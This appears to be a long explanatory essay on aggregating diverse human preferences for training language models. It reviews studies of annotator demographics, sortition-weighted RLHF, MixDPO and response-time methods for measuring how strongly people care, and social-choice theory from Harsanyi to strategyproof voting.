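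Other researchers do find group differences, though mostly modest ones. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports on labels for social media posts about US elections. The strongest link was between annotators' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link with ideology was 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) focuses on texts that polarised their annotators, and links the polarisation to ethnicity and gender even where few annotators came from the groups concerned.

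These results can fit together if groups differ mainly on particular content. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed one dataset on offensive language and another on hate speech. After they accounted for each annotator's tendency to rate high or low, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some had an effect in combination with features of the text. For example, hateful words influenced offensiveness ratings more strongly the older the annotator was. Orlikowski and Röttger's team also cite a finding by Goyal and others that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate attacks on LGBTQ people as more toxic. Such a difference hardly affects an average over thousands of unrelated texts, but it matters a lot for deciding how an assistant should handle those attacks.

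### Training on one group's feedback

Training on one group rather than another might change a model even if the groups overlap heavily. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in all. The researchers generated the answers with an openly available model without safety filtering so that raters would see plenty of objectionable ones.

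Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than differences in average scores. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within the six groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

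The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and repeated this with seven base models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
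| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small next to the effect of training itself. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's feedback. How the researchers merged the ratings also mattered more than which group they chose. When they kept only the majority's rating of each answer, the reduction fell to 0.158.

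OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. By its standard, training on liberal or White feedback made models more emotionally aware. Conservative and Black raters had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers than the others did, and they might score the trained models differently too. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects the models' behaviour, but it can't show whose feedback is better, because the groups may disagree about the standard any judge applies.

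### Whether demographic groups should count

Developers have reasons to keep demographic groups, rather than work only with individuals, even though demographics predict so little. The best reason is that members of a group can face the same harm even when they disagree about it. A model that handles a slur badly exposes everyone the slur targets to that harm, including those who say they don't mind. Discrimination law in many countries also protects people by characteristics such as sex, race and religion, and a developer can't answer a complaint by pointing out that these explain only 3% of the variation in ratings. Demographic categories also make developers easier to hold to account, since outsiders can compare the share of women in a panel with the census but can't easily verify a cluster that the developer's software produced.

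The argument against group weights is that they treat a group's members as interchangeable. Suppose that in YES OR NO, 70% of the religion's members object to the jokes and 30% enjoy them. If the developer records one view for the whole group, the 30%'s view is lost, and giving the group more weight strengthens the view they reject. Finer categories help only to a limited extent, because each one has fewer annotators and can still contain a minority of its own. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group also risks producing one stereotyped opinion where the real group holds many, a problem that Orlikowski and Pei's team discuss.

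Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of demographic categories. These categories are useful for recruiting annotators and for checking whom a finished model harms, but they are a poor substitute for asking people what they want. A sensible default is therefore to give each individual the same influence and use demographics to correct for who is missing from the pool. A developer who then gives a group more than its population share should have to explain why that group, with those boundaries, deserves it.

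### Selecting annotators by lot

Citizens' assemblies already recruit in roughly this way. They use sortition, drawing members at random subject to quotas so that the assembly resembles the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to PRISM, a public dataset that records people's demographics and their preferences between chatbot answers. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people and set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match the US adult population.

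Many different panels can satisfy the quotas, so the procedure defines a lottery over them. It makes the smallest chance that anyone has of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Each person i ends up with a probability π_i of being on the panel, and people from groups that are scarce in the pool tend to have higher probabilities. The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel S of k people and trains only on their comparisons. The "soft panel" method keeps everyone and weights them by π_i. If L_i is the model's average error on person i's comparisons, training minimises

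$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

Because L_i is an average, labelling more comparisons doesn't give anyone more influence. The soft objective equals the hard one averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama models with panels of 145 people, generated 40 questions for each principle, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers. At the largest model size, 8 billion parameters, answers from the model trained with the hard panel beat those from a model trained on the whole pool 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the soft panel.

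The gap between these figures is puzzling because the two methods have the same objective on average. It may be due to chance, since the researchers drew only one panel, or to repetition. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the full pool's model trained on each of its comparisons twice. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the hard panel's training until the model had changed by about as much as the others, but that still left about 12 repetitions. The soft panel and the full pool used the same comparisons, so 52.0% is the cleaner estimate of the effect of reweighting, which is small. Even that figure combines the effect of the demographic weights with the effect of giving each rater equal influence, which ordinary training on the full pool does not do.

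The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. The rest lived elsewhere, 27 of them in Britain, but matched US proportions for traits such as age and religion. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right shares of women and older people but hardly any older women. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

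Choosing and weighting groups can't recover a preference that the comparisons never tested. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, addresses this problem. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, it found that the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If both answers in every FRANKNESS comparison are near 2, annotators from B can't show that they want 8, however much weight they have.

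### Choosing whom to ask

Human feedback is expensive, so developers increasingly use a model to predict many of the labels. The predictions are better for some people than for others, so developers have to decide whose real answers to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) proposes a method for allocating a limited budget of questions.

Each person has a profile and the same number M of comparisons, and a base model estimates how likely the person is to prefer each answer. The method scores how well the data represent person i with a number U_i, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels. A real answer removes the error on that comparison. The method then asks whichever question adds most to a measure of total welfare. For person i and comparison j, the gain is approximately

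$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here s_ij is the expected error in the guess. The method estimates this error by comparing the base model's prediction with those of three other models. The weight w_i is larger for people the developer has decided to prioritise. The last factor depends on ρ, which controls how much extra attention goes to people the data represent badly. If ρ is 1, the factor is 1 and has no effect. If ρ is −5, removing the same amount of error is worth 56% more for someone with a U of 0.8 than for someone with a U of 0.9. As ρ falls further, the method approaches maximin. After each question, the method updates that person's U_i and chooses again. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step choice maximises the estimated welfare for a given budget.

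They tested it on four collections of simulated people, using real answers as the labels already in the dataset. With equal weights and a ρ of 1, asking 20% of the questions removed about 46% of the labelling error, while choosing the same number of questions at random removed 20%. They then trained models on the resulting data, but with ρ set to −5 and double weight for a randomly chosen tenth of the people. These models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought.

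The priorities clearly affected the data. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of the chosen tenth directed more than a third of the budget to them and raised their average U by 9 to 10 percentage points, but left everyone else somewhat worse off. Much of this difference disappeared in training. On the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of the priorities, the trained models' scores for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 percentage points. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones had a larger effect than choosing whom to favour, raising scores by at least 0.37 points.

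The people and their preferences were synthetic, so the method still needs a trial with real annotators, whose answers may be noisy or inconsistent. It also solves a narrower problem than the paper's title suggests. Extra questions make a person's labels more accurate but don't give that person more weight in training, where everyone has the same number of comparisons. The trained model also receives each user's profile, so it can give different people different answers. The FRANKNESS assistant can't tell A from B, so its developer would still have to choose a single setting even with perfect labels for every user.

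## Measuring how strongly people care

Even perfect labels of this kind would show only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Training on comparisons narrowly favours medium length, even though it has the lowest average utility of the three.

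Developers can collect several signals of intensity, but each also picks up other things:

- Confidence is how sure people are about which answer they prefer. Someone can be certain that they'd rather have a bulleted list and hardly mind getting a paragraph. A patient can be unsure whether a blunt prognosis would help, and still have a lot riding on it.
- Quality belongs to the answer. An answer with a wrong sum is much worse than a correct one, even to an annotator who has no use for the sum.
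- Habits of using a scale differ. Some people call every difference "much better", while others almost never use the top grade.

### Graded labels

Many developers ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023, the options ran from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. A developer can turn each grade into a margin m, which is larger for stronger grades, and add it to the loss for an annotator who prefers y to y′:

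$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y') - m\big)$$

The margin makes training push the two scores further apart, but it does little for a minority with intense preferences. If the current score gap is d and the margin is m, the comparison pushes the gap wider with strength σ(m − d). When the scores are equal, this strength is 0.5 without a margin and approaches 1 as the margin grows, so even the strongest grade can't quite double a comparison's effect. With two answers, margins can therefore never give the higher score to the one preferred by a minority smaller than a third.

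In YES OR NO, suppose the 60% always pick X with a grade of 1, and the 40% always pick Y with a grade of 3. A developer could use these grades in several ways:

| Use of the grades | Fitted lead of X over Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | +0.41 | X |
| Add them as margins | +0.40 | X |
| Multiply each comparison's loss by its grade | −0.69 | Y |
| Fit the score gap to the average grade | −0.60 | Y |

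Y has the higher total utility, but the margin term hardly changes the result. Margins are more useful when annotators agree, because they help a reward model separate clearly good answers from clearly bad ones. A developer who wants to maximise total utility should use the grades as weights or fit them directly.

Both of those methods depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. Y wins under either only if "much better" counts for more than one and a half times as much as "slightly better", and the developer chose that ratio without measuring it. The usual question, "How much better is this answer?", also invites people to judge quality. Asking "How much would you mind getting the other answer?" comes closer to measuring intensity.

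### Repeated choices

Researchers can also ask the same person the same question several times, varying the order of the answers. If someone picks y with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model gives a utility gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, picking y in 15 of 20 trials suggests a gap of about 1.1.

Repeated choices can show how strongly someone prefers an option only when the preference is fairly weak. With a utility gap of 3 between the options, 38% of people would pick their favourite in all 20 trials, and with a gap of 6, 95% would, so a perfect record is weak evidence of which gap a person has. People also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent.

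People who choose consistently may not care much about the choice. Nearly everyone offered $10 or $10.01 would take the larger sum every time, although almost nobody cares about a cent. The choice is easy because the smaller sum has no advantage. Someone choosing between a blunt and a gentle prognosis, however, may waver because they care about both honesty and comfort.

Consistency also depends on noise, as it does in pooled comparisons. A careful annotator with a gap of 1 and noise of 0.25 picks the favourite 98% of the time, while a careless one with a gap of 3 and noise of 3 does so only 73% of the time. Judging by consistency would wrongly suggest that the careful annotator has the stronger preference.

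### MixDPO and varying preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to account for preference strength without collecting anything new. Standard DPO assumes that an annotator picks the better answer with probability σ(s·Δ), where Δ is the model's estimate of the reward gap and s is a fixed sensitivity. MixDPO instead draws s from a probability distribution, which it learns during training:

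$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sigma(s\,\Delta)\right]$$

The researchers tried two families of distributions, LogNormal and Gamma. They trained two small language models on each of three datasets and tested them on 425 held-out examples per dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a baseline that had no preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

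| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the Gamma version on PRISM with Pythia. The same version scored 11 and 17 points below DPO on Anthropic's data. LogNormal was at least as good as DPO in every comparison, but its gain was statistically significant only on PRISM with Pythia. It added about 2% to training time.

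On PRISM, both versions also widened the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers for every demographic characteristic the researchers examined. This is encouraging, though a wider gap can also simply mean that training changed the model more.

These gains don't show that MixDPO gives more weight to people who care more. Every comparison uses the same distribution of s, so the method cannot identify which annotators felt strongly. In effect, it replaces the usual S-shaped curve with another one. If the only answers to fit are choices between X and Y, and 60% favour X, the new curve still ranks X higher. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences, but not in their direction.

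They also suggest using the learned spread of s to measure how much preference strength varies in a dataset. The spread shrank quickly on Anthropic's data and stayed wider on the other two datasets. But people who want opposite things also make pooled choices look less decisive, so a wide spread may partly reflect disagreement about which answer is better.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they like one option much more than the other. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate average utility from the response times of anonymous annotators who each make only one choice.

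They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence for the two options accumulates over time as a random walk that starts at zero. It drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v, the person's utility gap, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The chance of picking the preferred option is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision time is (b/v)·tanh(bv). With b set to 1, this gives:

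| Utility gap v | Chance of picking the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | 0.17 |

As preferences get stronger, decision times keep falling even after choices have become almost certain, so they can distinguish between strong preferences that repeated choices cannot. The estimator gives each choice a sign for its direction and a weight that depends on how long it took. With b at 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one made after 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one made after 2 has almost no weight. Echenique and colleagues prove that if b is known, the average of these signed weights is an unbiased estimate of the population's average utility gap, however preferences vary.

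In YES OR NO, suppose the 60% prefer X by a gap of 1, the 40% prefer Y by a gap of 3, and b is 1. X gets 53% of the picks, as in the earlier table. But the average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so given enough data, the response-time estimate correctly ranks Y above X.

In practice b is unknown, so the method estimates it, mainly from the fastest responses. The researchers tested the full method on simulated data and on people's choices between money sooner and more money later. It performed about as well as a version given the true boundary. A method that used only choices stopped improving at a fixed error, however much data it had.

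The most doubtful assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. For someone with a gap of 1, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases the average response time from 0.76 to 1.93 units and the chance of picking their favourite from 88% to 98%. This person cares just as much but is more cautious. Their preference would look weaker if measured by response times and stronger if measured by repeated choices.

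Reading causes a bigger problem for language models. Comparing two long answers might take a minute, most of it spent reading, so slow readers and people working in a second language could lose influence. The paper proposes adjustments for reading time and for differing boundaries, but the money choices involved no long texts. An accidental click also looks like a very strong preference. Even when the timing is accurate, a decision can be fast because it is easy, as with the extra cent. Response times are easy to record, but a trial with real annotators should compare them with other measures before anyone uses them as weights for an assistant.

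### Importance ratings across topics

Developers can also ask people to rate how much each topic matters to them, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person's comparisons on a topic are then weighted by their rating for that topic divided by their average rating. Someone who rates religion 5 and nine other topics 1 has an average of 1.4, so their comparisons about religion get a weight of 3.6 and all their others get 0.7. Someone who rates all ten topics 5 gets a weight of 1 on every topic.

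This rescaling removes the advantage of calling everything important. It also hides any real difference between someone who cares about everything and someone who cares about nothing. This raises the separate problem of comparing one person's scale with another's. Vote budgets make people trade off topics more directly.

People can consider a topic important and still care little about the difference between two particular answers. In FRANKNESS, a user may rate honesty about illness 5 for importance and be equally happy with any setting from 6 to 8. People may also rate what they think matters to society, rather than what affects them. Importance ratings are therefore better suited to choosing topics for more detailed questions than to settling individual comparisons.

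### How little extra information is enough

If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong, opposite preferences. A little more information from each person can distinguish the two populations. If everyone answers the same question again, independently of the first time, 50% of the indifferent population will repeat their choice, compared with 91% of the divided population if the utility gap is 3.

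Halpern and colleagues describe more general results by Chidambaram and others and by Ge and others. Both groups assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features, as in some of the reward models described earlier. Under mild further conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which sets of weights people have and how common each set is. One result covers noisy Bradley–Terry annotators, and the other covers annotators who make no errors.

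Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also show how strongly they care. In a version of FRANKNESS, half the users rank the settings 2, 5, 8 and the other half rank them 8, 5, 2. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when asked to choose among all three, the divided population never picks 5, while an indifferent one picks it a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri and others proved that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices identify the distribution of people's utilities almost completely.

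These results require a lot of data and the right assumptions, and they still leave the zero point of each person's utilities arbitrary. Shirali and colleagues show that, for this reason, only weighted sums of utilities rank answers the same way under every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. Maximin and Nash welfare need a zero point for each person, which has to come from a source other than the comparisons.

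### Consistency against sample efficiency

Even if the data contain enough information, a simple training method may not be able to use it. As explained earlier, no method can reliably find the answer with the highest average utility from anonymous comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues show that linking two comparisons by the same person allows a partial correction. Let Δ be a person's utility gap, with average Δ̄ and variance V across people. The share who pick the first answer is then approximately

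$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Standard DPO leaves out the second term. In YES OR NO with gaps of 1 and 3, the average gap in favour of X is −0.6 and V is 3.84. The formula predicts that X gets 35% of the picks without the second term and 48% with it; the true share is 46%. The linked comparisons make it possible to estimate V. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy from a middling answer towards the two answers with the highest average utility.

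An exact method needs more information. If each comparison has one label from every type of user, and the types are equally common, Shirali and colleagues prove that a modified DPO loss using only the comparisons on which all types agree is consistent. This means that, given unlimited data, it finds the policy with the best average utility, allowing for the usual penalty on drift. When n types answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a unanimous verdict favours the first answer is σ(n·Δ̄), where Δ̄ is the average utility gap between the two answers, so the gap can be calculated from that chance.

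This method works because people with weak preferences are more likely to choose against them. Suppose one type of person prefers X with a gap of 2 and another prefers Y with a gap of 6. One person of each type would make the same choice about 12% of the time, and 98% of those shared choices would be Y. Because the method infers intensity from noise in people's choices, it would mistake a careful person's mild preference for a strong one, as would measuring intensity from repeated choices.

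The method also wastes most of the data on contested questions, because it uses only comparisons on which all types agree. If two types favour one answer with a gap of 3 and two favour the other equally strongly, all four agree only 0.4% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no consistent loss can use the other 99.6% if it depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them. A developer who trains the policy directly on comparisons must therefore choose between learning the right average and using the data efficiently.

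The researchers tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method's ranking of answers matched the true average utility in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for standard DPO. For separate reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. The researchers built the training set by drawing new labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, so these gains don't reflect what would be lost by discarding disagreements.

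The practical alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data before training the policy. This uses the disagreements, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and train several reward models instead of one.

### Collecting intensity data

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Ask which answer the person prefers, how much they would mind getting the other, and how sure they are, as three separate questions. Have different people check factual quality.
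2. Link each person's answers with a pseudonym, and ask everyone for at least two comparisons on each contested topic. Include some best-of-three questions.
3. Give everyone a few shared test items, such as a trivial difference in punctuation, to reveal how they use the scale.
4. Repeat some questions days later with the answers in a different order. Record response times, along with each person's reading speed on neutral text, but don't use them as weights yet.
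5. Before looking at the results, decide how grades will become numbers and how those numbers will enter the loss. Then train with and without them.

Some warning signs suggest that a measure is recording something other than intensity:

| Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A person grades trivial and serious differences alike | Habits of using the scale |
| Grades follow factual errors, whoever the annotator is | Quality |
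| Grades rise and fall with how sure people say they are | Confidence |
| Slow readers or second-language speakers appear to care less about everything | Reading time |
| Giving annotators more time changes which group appears to care more | Noise or caution |
| The winner changes when "much better" counts as 2 instead of 3 | The developer's choice of numbers |

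## Comparing strength of feeling between people, and discouraging exaggeration

Even a measure without these faults may not allow comparisons between people. A developer may learn that Ana minds a bad answer about religion three times as much as she minds one about formatting, and that Ben minds it twice as much as he minds one about formatting. It doesn't follow that Ana minds the religious answer more than Ben does. Adding their intensities requires a common unit. Once people know that intensity counts, they also have a reason to overstate theirs.

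### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 90% chance of tea and a 10% chance of water, and has three premises:

- Each person's preferences are consistent enough that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
- The group's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the same way.
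- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c$$

By the last premise, W can depend only on the list of everybody's utilities. A 50–50 lottery between two outcomes gives each person a utility halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the same is true for the group. A function that always maps midpoints to midpoints is linear, which here means a weighted sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when they define total welfare.

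The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They could even be negative, unless we also assume that the group prefers x to y whenever somebody does and nobody prefers y. Requiring equal weights doesn't help without a common unit, because doubling Ana's utilities and halving her weight leaves W unchanged. In YES OR NO, the weighted sum gives Y if everybody has a weight of 1, but X if the weight of each member of the intense minority is changed to one third.

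Economists have also questioned the premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group might reasonably care how it reaches an outcome. If two people have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, the second premise makes the group indifferent between tossing a coin and handing the dose to one of them, although many people find the coin toss fairer. Amartya Sen questioned whether the utilities measure the right thing. Ana's 9 for coffee means she is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a 90% chance of tea with a 10% chance of water. A more cautious person with the same tastes would rate coffee higher, so the number reflects attitudes to risk as well as strength of preference.

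### Whether anyone can compare intensities

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. We can watch what Ana and Ben each give up for coffee, but this only shows how much each of them wants coffee compared with the other things they want. In 1938 Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the claim, but he thought it could not be refuted scientifically. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption.

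One reply is that people make such comparisons all the time, with some success, as when a parent decides which child needs the quiet room more. Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves in another person's position, and that it works because people are psychologically similar. This reply is weaker when a developer in one country is guessing how strongly users in another feel.

Another reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. In YES OR NO, Y has the higher total whenever a minority member cares more than one and a half times as much as a majority member. The assumed ratio of three could therefore be almost twice the true ratio without changing the answer. Robbins's objection rules out precise comparisons, but a developer may not need them when the case is lopsided.

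Refusing to compare strength of feeling isn't neutral either, because a majority vote between X and Y gives the same answer as adding up everybody's preferences as if they all had the same amount at stake. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) think the problem has no fully satisfactory answer, and agree with the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1956 "not only that we can guess intelligently but that we must guess intelligently".

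### Rescaling by range or by variance

Robbins's concession suggests another approach. Instead of measuring whose feelings are stronger, a developer can decide that everyone should have the same total influence and rescale their utilities accordingly. Rescaling by range sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)-\min_y u_i(y)}{\max_y u_i(y)-\min_y u_i(y)}$$

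Adding the results is called relative utilitarianism. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a particular list of axioms, adapted from Arrow's so that intensity can matter.

Rescaling by variance instead gives everyone's utilities the same spread across all m options, where ū is the person's average:

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)-\bar u_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_y \left(u_i(y)-\bar u_i\right)^2}}$$

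The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend rescaling by variance as a better account of what it means to give everybody an equal say. Suppose there are 100 options. Carla likes 99 of them equally and hates one, while Dev likes 50 and hates 50. Rescaling by range gives both of them a gap of 1 between liked and hated options, although Dev's opinion affects far more of the possible choices. Rescaling by variance gives more weight to Carla's objection because she has only one, with a gap of about 10 for her and 2 for Dev.

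With two options, both methods remove all differences in intensity. The raw totals in YES OR NO are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for X and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Y, so Y wins. Rescaling by range gives everybody a gap of 1, so the totals become 0.6 and 0.4, and X wins. Rescaling by variance also gives everybody the same gap, so under either method the option with more supporters wins.

Intensity matters again when the options cover several issues, because a person can then care more about one issue than about the others. Suppose the assistant's developer must settle ten separate yes-or-no issues, including the religious jokes, and each person's utility is the sum of their stakes in the issues that go their way. A person's range is the sum of all their stakes. If every combination of decisions counts as an option, their spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squared stakes.

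| Person | Stake in the jokes | Stake in each of the nine other issues | Weight on the jokes, by range | Weight on the jokes, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild about everything | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Intense about the jokes | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Intense about everything | 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Mild, with few other concerns | 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

If the majority resembles the first row and the minority the second, Y wins under either method, because the minority's weight is more than 1.5 times the majority's. If the minority resembles the third row, X wins. Rescaling treats people who care deeply about everything the same as people who care mildly about everything. It also gives the most weight on the jokes to the last person, who cares no more about them than the majority does but cares little about anything else. A developer who rescales is therefore measuring priorities,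 and should defend the result as an equal division of influence rather than as an estimate of who suffers most.

The answer also depends on which options are listed. Suppose there is a third option, Z, in which the assistant refuses to discuss the religion at all. The majority's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and −1, and the minority's are 0, 3 and 1. Rescaling by range now gives totals of 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.13 for Z. Adding Z makes Y win, even though Z comes last. This violates Arrow's condition that a third option should not change how the other two are ranked. Raw sums satisfy that condition.

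### What happens when people exaggerate

So far everyone has reported their preferences honestly. In FRANKNESS, suppose the developer asks each person for their favourite setting and uses the average. Honest reports of 2 from group A and 8 from group B give 4.4. If B's members report 10 instead, the average rises to 5.2, which is closer to what they want. If A's members then report 0, the average falls to 4.0. Neither group can now move the average any closer to what it wants, because they are already reporting opposite ends of the scale.

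B is worse off than before anybody exaggerated. The figure of 4.0 contains almost no information about preferences, since it is just B's 40% share of a ten-point scale. It would be the same if A wanted 3.5 and B wanted 4.5. An outsider could easily mistake it for a considered compromise.

The Borda count, which pooled reward models approximate, has a similar weakness. In the earlier example about a contested policy, the balanced answer, which set out both sides, came first with an average share of 72.5%. The 55% who support the policy could pretend to prefer a refusal to the balanced answer. The balanced answer's share would then fall to 45%, the refusal's would rise to 50%, and the answer arguing for the policy would win with 55%.

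A rule is strategyproof if nobody ever gains by misreporting. On a single yes-or-no question, such a rule has to ignore reported intensity and use only which side each person is on. If reporting an intensity of 10 could ever produce outcome Y where an honest 3 would produce X, everyone who prefers Y would report 10.

A vote can still take intensity into account through its threshold. If the developer already knows that people who object to such jokes usually care three times as much as people who want them, X should need more than 75% of the vote, because that is the share at which the two sides' totals are equal. With 60% support, X fails. Nobody gains by lying about which side they are on. Casella and Sanchez cite a result by John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey that, in a very large electorate, a vote with the right threshold can maximise welfare. The developer has to know before the vote how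 intensities are distributed, perhaps from an earlier survey in which respondents had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

### Medians

For a numerical setting such as frankness, taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. With 60% of people at 2, the median is 2. A member of B who reports 10 instead of 8 doesn't change the median, because both numbers are above it. Reporting a number below 2 could only move the result further from what that person wants.

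Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules have this property when preferences are single-peaked. He considered rules that look only at people's favourite settings, treat everyone alike, and never choose a setting if another would be better for someone and worse for no one. Every strategyproof rule of this kind adds n − 1 fixed "phantom" votes to the n real ones and takes the median of all the votes. Splitting the phantoms equally between the two ends of the scale gives the ordinary median.

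Other phantoms produce more of a compromise. With six people at 2, four at 8, and one phantom at each whole number from 1 to 9, the median of the 19 votes is 4. Averaging also gave 4 when both sides exaggerated, but here people reach it by voting truthfully. The developer has to place the phantoms before seeing the votes.

None of these rules takes into account how much people care. Suppose each person's loss is proportional to the distance from their favourite setting, and the loss per step is three times as large for members of B as for members of A. The average loss at 2 is then 0.4 × 6 × 3 = 7.2, and at 8 it is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The ordinary median is still 2, even though the average loss there is twice as large as at 8.

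### Strategyproof training

A language model answers many kinds of query, so its behaviour can't be described by a single number. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if people may have any preferences over the outcomes, a rule that doesn't use chance and can select at least three outcomes is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Researchers who want strategyproof training have to restrict the preferences or the possible behaviours.

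Wojtowicz and colleagues do this by assuming, as in their result on random annotators, that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features and that each query has two possible answers. They describe voting by issues, which treats each query as a separate issue. Each person votes for the answer they prefer, and a rule turns the votes into a probability for each answer. Any rule works if extra support never lowers an answer's probability and a unanimous choice always wins. Since a person's total utility is the sum of their gains across queries, voting honestly on every query is best for them, whatever anyone else does.

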